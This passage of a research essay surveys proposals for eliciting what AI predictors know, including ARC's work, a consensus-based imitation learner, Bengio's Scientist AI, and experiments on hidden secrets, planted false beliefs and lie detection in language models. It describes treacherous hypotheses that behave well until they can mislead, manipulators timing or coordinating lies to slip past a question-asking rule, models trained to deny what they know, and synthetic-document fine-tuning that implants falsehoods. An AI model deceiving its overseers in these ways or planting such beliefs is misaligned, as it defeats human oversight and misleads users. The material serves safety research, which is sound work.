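ARC's work has since shifted towards a narrower problem, estimating a network's average output from its weights more efficiently than by running it on sampled inputs. The matching sampling principle, which dates from about 2025, is the conjecture that for any architecture, some mechanistic method can at least match sampling on average over random networks. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights. The algorithm calculates statistics of each layer's activity from those of the previous layer. ARC has also launched a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve on its algorithms.

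Success with random networks would still be far from solving the vault problem, because random networks have no aims and no learned knowledge of diamonds. Trained networks contain structure that makes the simple estimates fail, and ARC hopes to record that structure as training creates it. Cryptographers generally believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn how it works from the finished code, and a trained network might be similarly opaque. Watching training would also help against a malign predictor that no longer contains a record of how its beliefs went wrong.

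The 2026 overview lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and its author says he can't begin to describe how it would work, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic. The main plan is to estimate the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model to reduce that estimate.

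Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for neural networks is practical, which he gives less than even odds. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives at about 10%. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Matolcsi had put the chance of success close to zero.

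Christiano still thinks explanations will let developers train models on the causes of what the sensors show, which is what the vault's owner needs. ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because he expects finding explanations to be the harder part.

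## Consensus among hypotheses and the Scientist AI: proposals that work on the predictor

Nobody can yet produce the explanations of a trained network that ARC's detector needs. Two other proposals don't need them, because they change how the predictor uses its hypotheses or how engineers train it. One makes the system ask a person for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. The other, Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, trains a predictor to approximate the beliefs an ideal reasoner would hold about statements in ordinary language.

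### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

In the two-hypothesis vault, the owner heard "88%" because the predictor averaged its hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, replace the average with a minimum. Their learner imitates a person, the "demonstrator", and its hypotheses are models of how that person chooses actions. At each step, the learner does the following:

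1. It updates the weights of its hypotheses, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose herself.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one that has at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives to the demonstrator choosing it. It takes the action with that probability.
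4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the demonstrator is a guard who ends each day by locking the vault, locking it and inspecting the camera, or leaving it open. After some months, three hypotheses about her remain. The manipulative one matches the true one until the evening when a thief is coming. The third is a rough approximation that leaves out what makes her inspect the camera.

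| Hypothesis | Weight | Ordinary evening: lock / inspect / leave open | Evening of the theft: lock / inspect / leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 60% | 90% / 10% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 99% |
| True | 30% | 90% / 10% / 0% | 20% / 80% / 0% |
| Rough | 10% | 80% / 20% / 0% | 80% / 20% / 0% |

With α at 5%, the learner keeps all three hypotheses. On an ordinary evening, it locks the vault 80% of the time, inspects the camera 10% of the time, and asks the guard 10% of the time. On the evening of the theft, the lowest probability that any of the hypotheses gives is 1% for locking and zero for each of the other two actions, so the learner asks the guard with a probability of 99%. It never leaves the vault open on its own, whereas a learner that averaged the three hypotheses would have done so with a probability of 59%.

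If the guard answers by inspecting the camera, the manipulative hypothesis loses all its weight because it assigned that choice zero probability. The weight of the true hypothesis rises to 92%.

The choice of α matters a great deal:

| α | Hypotheses kept | Chance of asking, ordinary evening | Chance of asking, evening of the theft | Chance of leaving the vault open to the thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
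| 5% | All three | 10% | 99% | 0% |
| 20% | Manipulative and true | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| 40% | Manipulative only | 0% | 0% | 99% |

At 40%, the learner drops the true hypothesis because its weight is only a third of the 90% that it and the manipulative hypothesis have together. No remaining hypothesis disagrees with the manipulative one, so the learner lets the thief in almost every time.

### The guarantee and its price

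Cohen and colleagues prove that this is unlikely to happen if α is small compared with w, the weight that the true hypothesis has in the prior:

P(the learner ever drops the true hypothesis) ≤ α / w.

If w is 10% and α is 0.1%, the risk is at most 1%. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. The price of a small α is more questions. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

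E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because the total is finite, the learner asks more and more rarely, though it may never stop altogether.

Their main result is that events that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator acted the whole time are also unlikely when the learner takes over, as long as the learner keeps the true hypothesis. The proof assumes the environment is "fair", meaning an action has the same effects whoever takes it. The result doesn't require listing the bad events in advance or limiting how bad they can be.

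However, the bound is extremely loose. With the guard's three actions, w at 10%, α at 0.1%, and 100 evenings, the formula gives a limit above 1, which rules nothing out, unless the guard's own chance of causing the event is below one in a number with tens of thousands of digits. There is also the 1% risk of dropping the true hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether better bounds are possible, and they call the dependence on w a weakness.

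Their simulation went much better than the bound suggests. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and picks restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if they find strong evidence that the recommendations no longer follow their tastes. The learner had about half a million models of the demonstrator and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or on roughly 4% of the requests, and no client quit. None of the models in this test behaved well in order to mislead later, so the result is evidence that the learner can ask rarely, but not that the method catches manipulators.

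The guarantee also assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, since no computational model will match a real person exactly. They also can't offer general guidance on estimating w, which α depends on. But the assumption is weaker than the one a predictor of the whole world would need. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the work, Cohen points out that the learner only has to model the demonstrator, and engineers can make the learner bigger than the demonstrator.

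### How many questions a manipulator can force

Christiano's main objection in the discussion under the post was that the learner might have to ask too many questions. Suppose there are N hypotheses, of which one is true, and N decisions to make. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses agree on a catastrophic action. On each of the others, only one bad hypothesis disagrees with the truth. Nobody knows in advance which decision is the dangerous one, so the learner has to ask every time, and the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought that w was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴), so the learner might never finish asking.

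Cohen agreed that the algorithm could do no better in this case, and said that the bound he had proved was worse. But he thought the case was a preposterous picture of real learning. Most hypotheses that start with more weight than the true one would get the first observations wrong, and the learner would discard at least half of them with each observation. Only hypotheses that deliberately predict well until they betray the user would survive. He concluded that how well the algorithm does depends on how much weight these treacherous hypotheses have compared with the true one.

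They disagreed about that ratio. Christiano said that if a model takes a trillion bits to specify, it would not be surprising if the intended model were 100 bits longer than a treacherous one. There would then be about 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models at least as simple as the intended one, because adding useless bits to a treacherous model produces more of them. An approach that needed resources in proportion to that number would be hopeless.

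Cohen's best guess was that the intended model would be shorter than a treacherous one. A treacherous model has to work out the truth and then decide when to depart from it, so the part that works out the truth should be simpler on its own. Christiano answered that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. And if Cohen were right, developers could use the simplest model that fits and would need no consensus rule. Cohen said that this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case it was wrong.

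Cohen and Christiano also argued about timing. One question can expose every hypothesis that chose that moment to lie, so the treacherous hypotheses do the most damage if they spread their lies out. Cohen thought that they wouldn't, because each would have to accept a worse moment for the benefit of the others. Christiano replied that a moment when discovery is nearly certain isn't a good moment. If there are two billion competent manipulators and the owner will answer only a billion questions, some of the best two billion opportunities must be fairly safe to exploit, and the manipulators should find them.

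This seems right if there are that many manipulators and they can estimate when the learner will ask. Cohen replied that if α is low enough, each manipulator can see by the time it chooses that any lie will trigger a question. Evan Hubinger suggested that they might instead cooperate, imitating the true hypothesis until the learner stopped consulting it and then all lying at once. Cohen answered that with a low enough α the learner would never stop consulting it, which the α/w result implies with high probability.

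Vanessa Kosoy sketched a variant that makes the dependence on the ratio explicit. Suppose we know that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all malign hypotheses together have at most ε. For a yes-or-no question, the learner adds up the weight behind each answer. If one answer leads by more than ε, the learner gives that answer, since malign hypotheses alone couldn't account for the lead. It also gives an answer if no remaining hypothesis supports the other one. Otherwise it asks.

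At first, each question removes about half of the surviving weight, and later questions each remove at least one hypothesis of weight δ. The total number of questions is therefore roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ, or about a dozen when ε is 10% and δ is 1%. Christiano accepted this estimate for people who always respond the same way to the same situation, and expected about ε²/δ² questions otherwise. He still gave a significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

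Kosoy suggested reducing the ratio by changing the prior. Part of the manipulators' advantage is that their simulation makes our data easier to locate. Her prior would still favor simple laws of physics, but it would draw the rules for reading data out of a world from a set of large, randomly wired machines, so that being easy to locate would no longer give much advantage. Christiano had tried something similar, and worried about enormous universes that carry out every possible computation and leave the reading rule to pick out the useful one. Kosoy replied that a random machine would be very unlikely to pick out the right one. Christiano also worried more broadly that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in a prior that people wrote down.

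Another commenter doubted that the result applied much to neural networks, arguing that most of the danger lies in the ways that gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. Christiano also worried that an efficient system would probably run one hypothesis most of the time and would need far more computation to consult the rest. Both concerns are serious for anyone who wants to build such a system, but the mathematics is still relevant because the manipulative hypotheses in the universal prior are a problem even for a perfect Bayesian.

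### Agreement about a person who can be fooled

The consensus rule addresses the malign world model but not the dishonest reporter. For an imitator of human answers, it makes the reporter's failure more certain, because a human simulator is a perfect imitator of a labeller. If a replica would fool the guard, the true hypothesis predicts that she will call the diamond safe. The manipulative hypothesis predicts the same, so the learner outputs "safe" without asking her. If it did ask, she would give the same wrong answer.

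An owner could instead apply the minimum to forecasts, since Cohen and colleagues prove that it also works for predicting sequences of observations. When the system predicts what someone opening the vault would find, one hypothesis gives "diamond there" 99% and the other gives it 1%. The lowest probabilities for "there" and "gone" are both 1%, so the system asks with the remaining 98% probability, and opening the vault answers the question.

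When nobody can look inside the room, the hypotheses may differ only about what is in it, and the owner would need a direct translator for each hypothesis to find the difference.

### Scientist AI: variables that have names

Bengio, a computer scientist who founded LawZero, proposed the Scientist AI with colleagues in 2025. LawZero's *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026) contains the formal case for the system's safety. The design is meant to avoid the translation problem by giving the system's variables names from the start.

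Each variable is a statement in natural language that is either true or false, such as "the diamond was on its pedestal at 3 a.m." Given a context x and a statement y, the predictor Q estimates the posterior probability P_n(y | x), where P_n is the prior updated on a fixed set of n observations. Bengio expects the predictor to handle statements it has seen no examples of, because it has learned how the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts, as current language models do to some extent.

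A step called contextualization rewrites the training data so that a claim that the diamond is safe becomes a statement that a particular person wrote this, with the source and date. Even if the claim is false, the statement about who made it is true. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs go in as plain facts. LawZero has specified what this step must do but hasn't provided a finished algorithm for it.

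Outside science and mathematics, most of the data would take the "someone wrote" form, so the predictor would get little practice with plain factual statements. LawZero therefore adds a component called the Explainer, which generates statements that might explain an observation. Whenever someone has written X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among these statements. The predictor must then assign "X is true" a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the statement helps explain the data.

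At the vault, suppose there is a 1% chance that a thief has swapped the diamond for a replica. The guard would write "the diamond is safe" 99% of the time either way. A scale under the pedestal has recorded a brief change in weight, which happens on 0.1% of ordinary nights and 50% of nights with a swap. Here are the answers an exact reasoner would give to two questions:

| Statement | Probability |
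|---|---|
| "The guard will write that the diamond is safe" | 99% |
| "The diamond is safe" | 17% |

The human simulator would give the first answer, and the direct translator would give the second. An ordinary language model trained to continue text might mix up the two, but here the owner can choose which one to ask for.

### What "without solving ELK" means

Bengio claims that predictive power can be separated from agency without solving ELK. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he treats the predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown" and is trained on statements whose truth is certain. With enough data and computation, he argues, it learns to say "true" only of things that follow from what it has been given.

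At worst, it might know that a statement is true and still answer "unknown", for example because it learned to report only what people could deduce. That would be a failure to elicit latent knowledge, but its confident answers would still be reliable. Bengio thinks that is enough for safety, because people can refuse any action that the system can't confirm is harmless.

Most questions about future harm have no certain answer, so he asks about probabilities instead. Even when it is uncertain whether a theft will occur, the prior and the data determine whether its posterior probability lies between 90% and 95%. A predictor can learn to answer questions of this kind, and the owner can act on the interval.

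This asymmetry is appealing and a weaker goal than ARC's. But a human simulator isn't cautious in the way Bengio needs, because a person looking at a convincing replica confidently says "safe". On training statements whose truth is certain, careful deduction and confident human judgment may give the same answers. Friedl and colleagues' theorem describes this tie. Bengio's guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and it assumes the predictor generalizes toward careful deduction.

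In reply to a question after the talk, Bengio said a related problem might be the hard part. The meaning of the latent statements might drift, so that "the diamond is safe" came to mean something else. He had arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested tests that compare how the system and a normal language model use words. Such tests could catch gross drift, but they seem less likely to catch a system that uses "the diamond is safe" to mean "the diamond looks safe", since the two statements go together in nearly all human writing.

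*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves the full ELK problem outside its scope and claims only to ease it. The predictor has to express its reasons as statements, and it assigns each one a probability that feeds into its answer. Training penalizes reasons that don't support the conclusion. Beliefs that the network can't put into words could still go unreported. The proposal therefore still needs a reporter, but it builds the reporter into the predictor and relies on natural language to keep it faithful.

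### What the safety theorem proves and assumes

LawZero surrounds the predictor with a guardrail that uses the predictor's own estimates of harm. The system withholds an answer if the estimated risk of releasing it exceeds that of staying silent by more than a set margin. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, its probability of causing a specified harm would exceed some threshold.

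The accuracy results apply in the limit of large computation. The predictor's answers then approach the posterior probabilities of statements that people could observe, and for other statements it can correctly determine whether the posterior probability lies in a given interval.

The safety theorem covers the time before that limit. It groups predictors into bands according to how far they are from the posterior, and bounds the chance that training has produced a dangerous one at any step:

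P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts to favor some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in the worst band, and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance that training produces one is at most one in a billion.

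The inequality is straightforward, and the argument depends on why C and R should be small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio illustrates this with Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn and a game takes about 100 moves, a player who moves at random wins with probability about 10⁻²⁰⁰.

For C, the claim is that nothing in training selects for harmful consequences. LawZero calls such training consequence-invariant. Engineers train on a fixed dataset and never choose between versions of the predictor based on what happened after deployment. Otherwise a predictor might score well by influencing people, for instance by getting engineers to give it more computing power. Bengio would also exclude training on outcomes that the system anticipates.

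### A correct posterior from a malign prior

One participant in the discussion of *formal inner alignment prospectus* distinguished two problems that people tend to group together. In the first, the universal prior is malign, so even a perfect search would arrive at a bad answer because the target people specified is wrong. In the second, the target is fine but the search is imperfect, and a harmful part arises inside the system and manipulates the search. Scientist AI could fail in either way.

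The theorem offers no protection if the target, P_n, is itself misled. It measures danger relative to P_n, and a manipulative hypothesis that has weight in the prior is part of P_n. In the two-hypothesis vault, P_n gives an 88% chance that the diamond is there, so a predictor that outputs 88% has zero error and is honest in LawZero's sense. The probability of harm that makes a predictor "dangerous" is also computed from P_n, so a misled posterior would be used to assess its own safety.

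LawZero says openly that its argument assumes a neutral prior and dataset, and that a prior engineered to steer people is outside its scope. In his talk, Bengio assumed that someone would supply a fairly flat, uninformed prior. But a prior that nobody engineered, such as the universal prior, may be malign too.

The guardrail gives partial protection. If the owner refuses any plan with an estimated risk of theft above 5%, the plan in the vault example is refused, because its estimated risk is still 12%. But if the manipulative program is 10 bits shorter than the true one, the estimate falls to about 1% and the plan goes ahead. The consensus rule would still catch that case if α were below about 0.1%. Michael Cohen worked on both proposals. A version of Scientist AI that also reported how far its leading hypotheses disagreed seems worth trying.

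The named variables may help more. LawZero expects that if the predictor explains data by positing a strategic agent, and can put this into words, the explanation will appear among the Explainer's suggestions, where people can read it. An owner could then ask for the probability that the camera's footage comes from agents who want to mislead its viewers. For the two-hypothesis vault, the answer would be 89%. The owner would not have to find the agents among the variables of an alien world. This would work only if the predictor represents the hypothesis in words rather than as an opaque calculation that happens to forecast well.

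### Whether training could produce a hidden optimizer

LawZero responds to the problem of imperfect search by arguing that a hidden optimizer must either reveal its planning in the explanations or produce a coherent pattern of errors about harm, and that such patterns are rare at every level of loss. The theorem applies to these errors whether they come from an inner optimizer, ordinary approximation error, or an explanation of the data that involves a hidden strategic actor.

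The ban on learning from consequences doesn't affect the kind of manipulator Christiano described, because Scientist AI's training still rewards predicting a fixed dataset well.

The Go example also makes the rarity argument look stronger than it is. The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰ treats each move as a separate lucky guess, so every good move adds about 6.6 bits of improbability. A mechanism that chooses good moves has a fixed description length, however many moves it makes. If a Go program took 5,000 bits to write, coin tosses would be more likely to produce it than to produce 800 good moves in a row. A hidden optimizer is a mechanism of this kind, since one aim can generate any number of coordinated lies. A predictor good enough to forecast what people and AI systems will do may already contain most of the machinery for planning, so turning it to another purpose might take few extra bits. The rarity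 argument depends mainly on how many, and that number affects both R and C.

The theorem also covers only harms that take many errors or very large ones. In the vault, the thief would need only one false "safe" on one night. That error is very large, from about 1% to 99%, but it occurs on a single question. LawZero's result on confident mistakes is that questions on which the predictor is sure and the posterior isn't become vanishingly rare as computation grows. This offers little protection if a manipulator can choose which questions those are.

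## Language-model experiments: truths withheld and falsehoods planted

The vault and its manipulators are thought experiments, but researchers have produced rough versions of both failures in real language models. In some experiments, a model has learned the right answer but gives a wrong one. In others, the researchers plant a false belief in the model, and its wrong answer reflects that belief. Because the researchers know the truth in both cases, they can score any method for recovering it.

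### Alice, Bob and the probes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. They trained a separate copy of each model on each set, producing 96 models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice, and followed a rule that produces consistent mistakes when it contained Bob. Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 23 + 41 = 74 and rejects 64. To decide whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he checks whether it is east of Greenwich.

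A probe then serves as the reporter. This simple classifier uses a model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, to score how likely an answer is to be true. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt instead.

On Alice's questions, the true answer and the model's own answer are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. The direct translator and the human simulator likewise score equally well in training because they give the same answers there. In this experiment, though, the researchers could check which answer the probe had learned to detect.

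In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the truth. Probe scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for always ranking true answers above false ones. On the hard questions, a probe that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, closing about three-quarters of the gap. When the questions didn't get harder between training and testing, the best method closed 89% of the corresponding gap.

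The result depends on the layer probed and the wording of the questions. In later layers, some probes tracked Bob's answers instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe came close to its best performance on its training questions, a choice that requires no trusted answers about Bob. In one model, varying the style of the questions cut the average share of the gap recovered from 63% to 41%, though adding a standard closing question brought it back to 61%.

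Two of the methods need almost no labels, because they look for a pattern in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. They could in principle train on hard questions that nobody can answer, which is what ELK requires. But both did worse when trained on all the questions. The share of the gap they recovered fell from 54% to 15% for one and from 54% to 36% for the other.

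Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector from the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95. Johnston and colleagues later found, however, that no detector worked across all their models and tasks.

I think the main reason for caution is that the same fine-tuning also taught each model to answer correctly under Alice's name, so the model had to keep the truth available for half of its task. A model trained only on the labels of people whom a replica can fool would see no such examples, and it might represent the truth less clearly or not at all.

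### Secrets in newer models

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction in its prompt, and a third answered questions in a way that fit the user's gender. A smaller AI model, acting as the auditor, was told what kind of secret to look for and received the output of one elicitation method at a time.

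The most effective methods used only the models' inputs and outputs. In one, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. In another, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy had less effect. The auditor found the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time with these methods. Methods that read the model's internal states also helped, but less.

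When the auditor asked directly for the secret word, nearly every method failed. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without first retrieving the secret, so the word appeared in its activations on only a fraction of the attempts. This is a problem for any reporter that reads a predictor's state, because the predictor's weights may contain knowledge that isn't used in the computation the reporter reads.

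The same experiment shows how easily a test can overstate the performance of internal methods. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the secret-word models on little besides the secret, and the methods for reading activations worked unrealistically well. The advantage disappeared after they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

The experimenters planted all these secrets themselves, whereas *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Qwen3 models, which have correct knowledge about sensitive topics but have already learned in training to conceal it. Supplying the first words of the reply again worked well, as did showing the model examples in the prompt and fine-tuning it for honesty. The best methods also worked on more capable open-weight models. For detecting lies, having a language model classify the answers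 came close to the best achievable result, and probes did about as well with less computation.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports two small tests of its method, which is meant to prevent misreporting. In one, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. The prompt rated the evaluator's suggestibility from 0.5 to 1.5. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for objecting and points equal to the suggestibility score for agreeing. After training, the researchers set the score to zero, a value not used in training.

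| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages combine runs with different outcomes. Of the nine runs with correct labels, six learned to respond to the labels and three kept agreeing with users, as the original model did.

The test is also easier than the vault, where no evaluator in training can recognise the replica as a fake. In the test, objecting to a wrong answer already earned more reward than agreeing whenever the suggestibility score was below 1, so the model only had to continue a pattern it had practised.

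In the other experiment, researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles labeled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. An AI judge rated 64.8% of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 82.0% for the original model before any slanted training. The labels therefore recovered a little under half of the loss. The judge and the model that wrote the training articles came from the same family, so *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* treats the size of the gain as uncertain.

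### Planting a falsehood

A perfect version of any of these methods would recover what the model believes. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how far researchers can change those beliefs.

The researchers' main method was synthetic document fine-tuning. They started from several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim is true, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then fine-tuned the target model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They planted 24 false claims this way, one at a time, mainly in a model with 70 billion parameters.

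The models used the planted claims in tasks that didn't mention them, such as writing code for a smart oven, and mostly maintained the claims when questioned. Telling a model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, and that it should reason from first principles, lowered its belief only slightly. In four-turn debates with a second AI model that pointed out contradictions, many of the models tried to persuade the second model that the planted claims were true. Giving the models more time to think made almost no difference, and they switched positions partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

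Two other methods did much worse. The best of 20 persuasive prompts got models to use a false claim in tasks, but the models often dropped it when challenged. Directly editing the relevant weights changed isolated answers without producing a coherent belief.

How well a claim took depended mostly on its plausibility:

| Kind of claim | Example | Under questioning | Do ordinary truth probes read it as true? |
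|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Holds | Yes |
| False version of an earlier event | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Holds | Yes |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly holds | Mostly |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often breaks down | Often not |

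The probability that the original model assigned to the false version of a claim was a good predictor of how well training would implant it. Slocum and colleagues labeled each document as synthetic and designed to make language models believe something false. This reduced belief in the obvious falsehoods but, surprisingly, hardly affected belief in the plausible ones.

The models did not come to believe the claim, however, when their training conversations opened with an instruction to pretend it was true. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the models answered as before.

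### What a probe reads after the belief has changed

Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on 200 general-knowledge questions and then applied them to the planted claims. For all but the most obvious falsehoods, the probes mostly classified the planted claim as true and the fact it had replaced as false.

In Mallen and colleagues' experiment, a probe could recover the truth from a model answering as Bob because the truth was still in the model's activations. Here the same kind of tool returned a falsehood, which for the deeply planted claims seems to match what the model believed. A better probe of the same kind would return the same answer with more confidence.

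The probes also classified a false claim as true when it came only from a persuasive prompt, even though the prompted models abandoned the claim under pressure. A "true" classification may therefore mean that the model believes the claim, or only that it is temporarily going along with it.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into the words they make the model more likely to produce. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output while a model processed an answer that relied on a false claim. The count was well above its normal level in the original model. In a model fine-tuned to believe the claim, the count was low for that claim but high for a different false claim.

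Their main experiment trained a single model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each claim placed before its document in a marked part of the prompt. The aim was for the model to believe any new claim placed there. On simple questions about claims it had never trained on, the original model gave answers that followed the claim without citing the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The count of "false" words for these claims was about as low as when the model recalled true facts.

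The researchers also chose a training rate at which the model believed a claim only when it was in the marked place. The model then accepts the falsehood on some occasions and gives its original answer on others. This experiment comes closest to a malign predictor whose errors occur where someone wants them, but here a person outside the model writes the claim and picks the occasion. None of these studies observed a hypothesis or component inside a model that predicted well to gain influence and then misled its users.

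These beliefs were also shallower than those planted by fine-tuning on a single claim, especially when a user pushed back. Further training that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt raised the scores, but Sutradhar and Roger point out that it also made the scores harder to trust, because the reward resembled the measure used to score the model.

### Traces of the earlier belief

A reporter might still find the old belief if it survives somewhere in the network. It clearly does survive when the planted falsehood is obvious. A model fine-tuned to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a passage containing it.

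Models often still know what other people think after a plausible falsehood is planted. While reasoning at length, a model with the planted baking claim mentioned that 350°F was the common advice, then decided that 450°F was best. An elicitation method that found the 350°F figure in the model's activations wouldn't identify it as the correct one. The figure could be a remnant of the original belief, or the model's accurate record of what it now considers a popular mistake.

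Slocum and colleagues also looked for differences between planted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and also used 20 facts they hadn't planted. They trained probes to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. These probes identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five false versions of earlier events.

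Even where the probes worked, they may not have been detecting disbelief, because they responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, which also explains why the models often named the planted claim when asked whether they held any surprising or unconventional beliefs. Someone planting a falsehood more carefully could avoid leaving this clue.

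Fine-tuning leaves other marks. In an early version of the method, the difference between the original and changed models' activations on unrelated web pages contained many words about the planted claim. Mixing more ordinary text into the training data made this mark fainter. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist. These marks can show that someone has tampered with a model's beliefs, and sometimes on what subject, but not what the model believed before.

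### Telling a lie from a false belief when nobody knows the truth

An owner who doesn't know the answer can still run some of these tests, such as raising the stakes. Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that false claims were true, then put it in situations where acting on them would cause real harm. It dropped many of the plausible claims, while the models with planted beliefs kept them. An answer that changes when the stakes rise was probably not a settled belief. But the test depends on the pretending model trying to avoid harm, and a manipulator trying to get the diamond stolen would have no such reason to stop pretending.

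Presenting contrary evidence is less informative. When a fictional web search returned the true account, many of the models with planted falsehoods abandoned the false one. But when the search returned the false account, the original model moved away from the truth by about as much. This shows that both kinds of model defer to authoritative sources, whichever belief they started with.

Counting "false" words may be better for catching a liar, since the signal comes from the model's own activations and the owner needn't know the truth to read it. A high count would suggest that the model is asserting something it takes to be false. A low count is ambiguous, because counts were low for both true facts and planted falsehoods. The method is also new and has been tested only on relatively small models that hadn't learned to hide this signal. The paper leaves open whether a model believes what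 it is told about its own situation, such as whether it is being tested, or just plays along.

The probe trained on 59 subjects and tested on the sixtieth comes closest to finding a corrupted belief, because it needs no answer for the subject being tested. But it needs many known falsehoods planted by the same method, and nobody has such a collection for a malign predictor. The falsehoods the probe missed were also the most plausible ones, which a manipulator would presumably prefer.

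An owner who kept an earlier copy of the model could compare the two. If the older copy represents "the diamond is safe" as false and the newer one doesn't, something has changed the belief, though the change might have been a correction. The experiments make this comparison look easy because their original models already represented the facts correctly. If a predictor started with a malign prior, its owner would have no sound earlier copy to compare it with.
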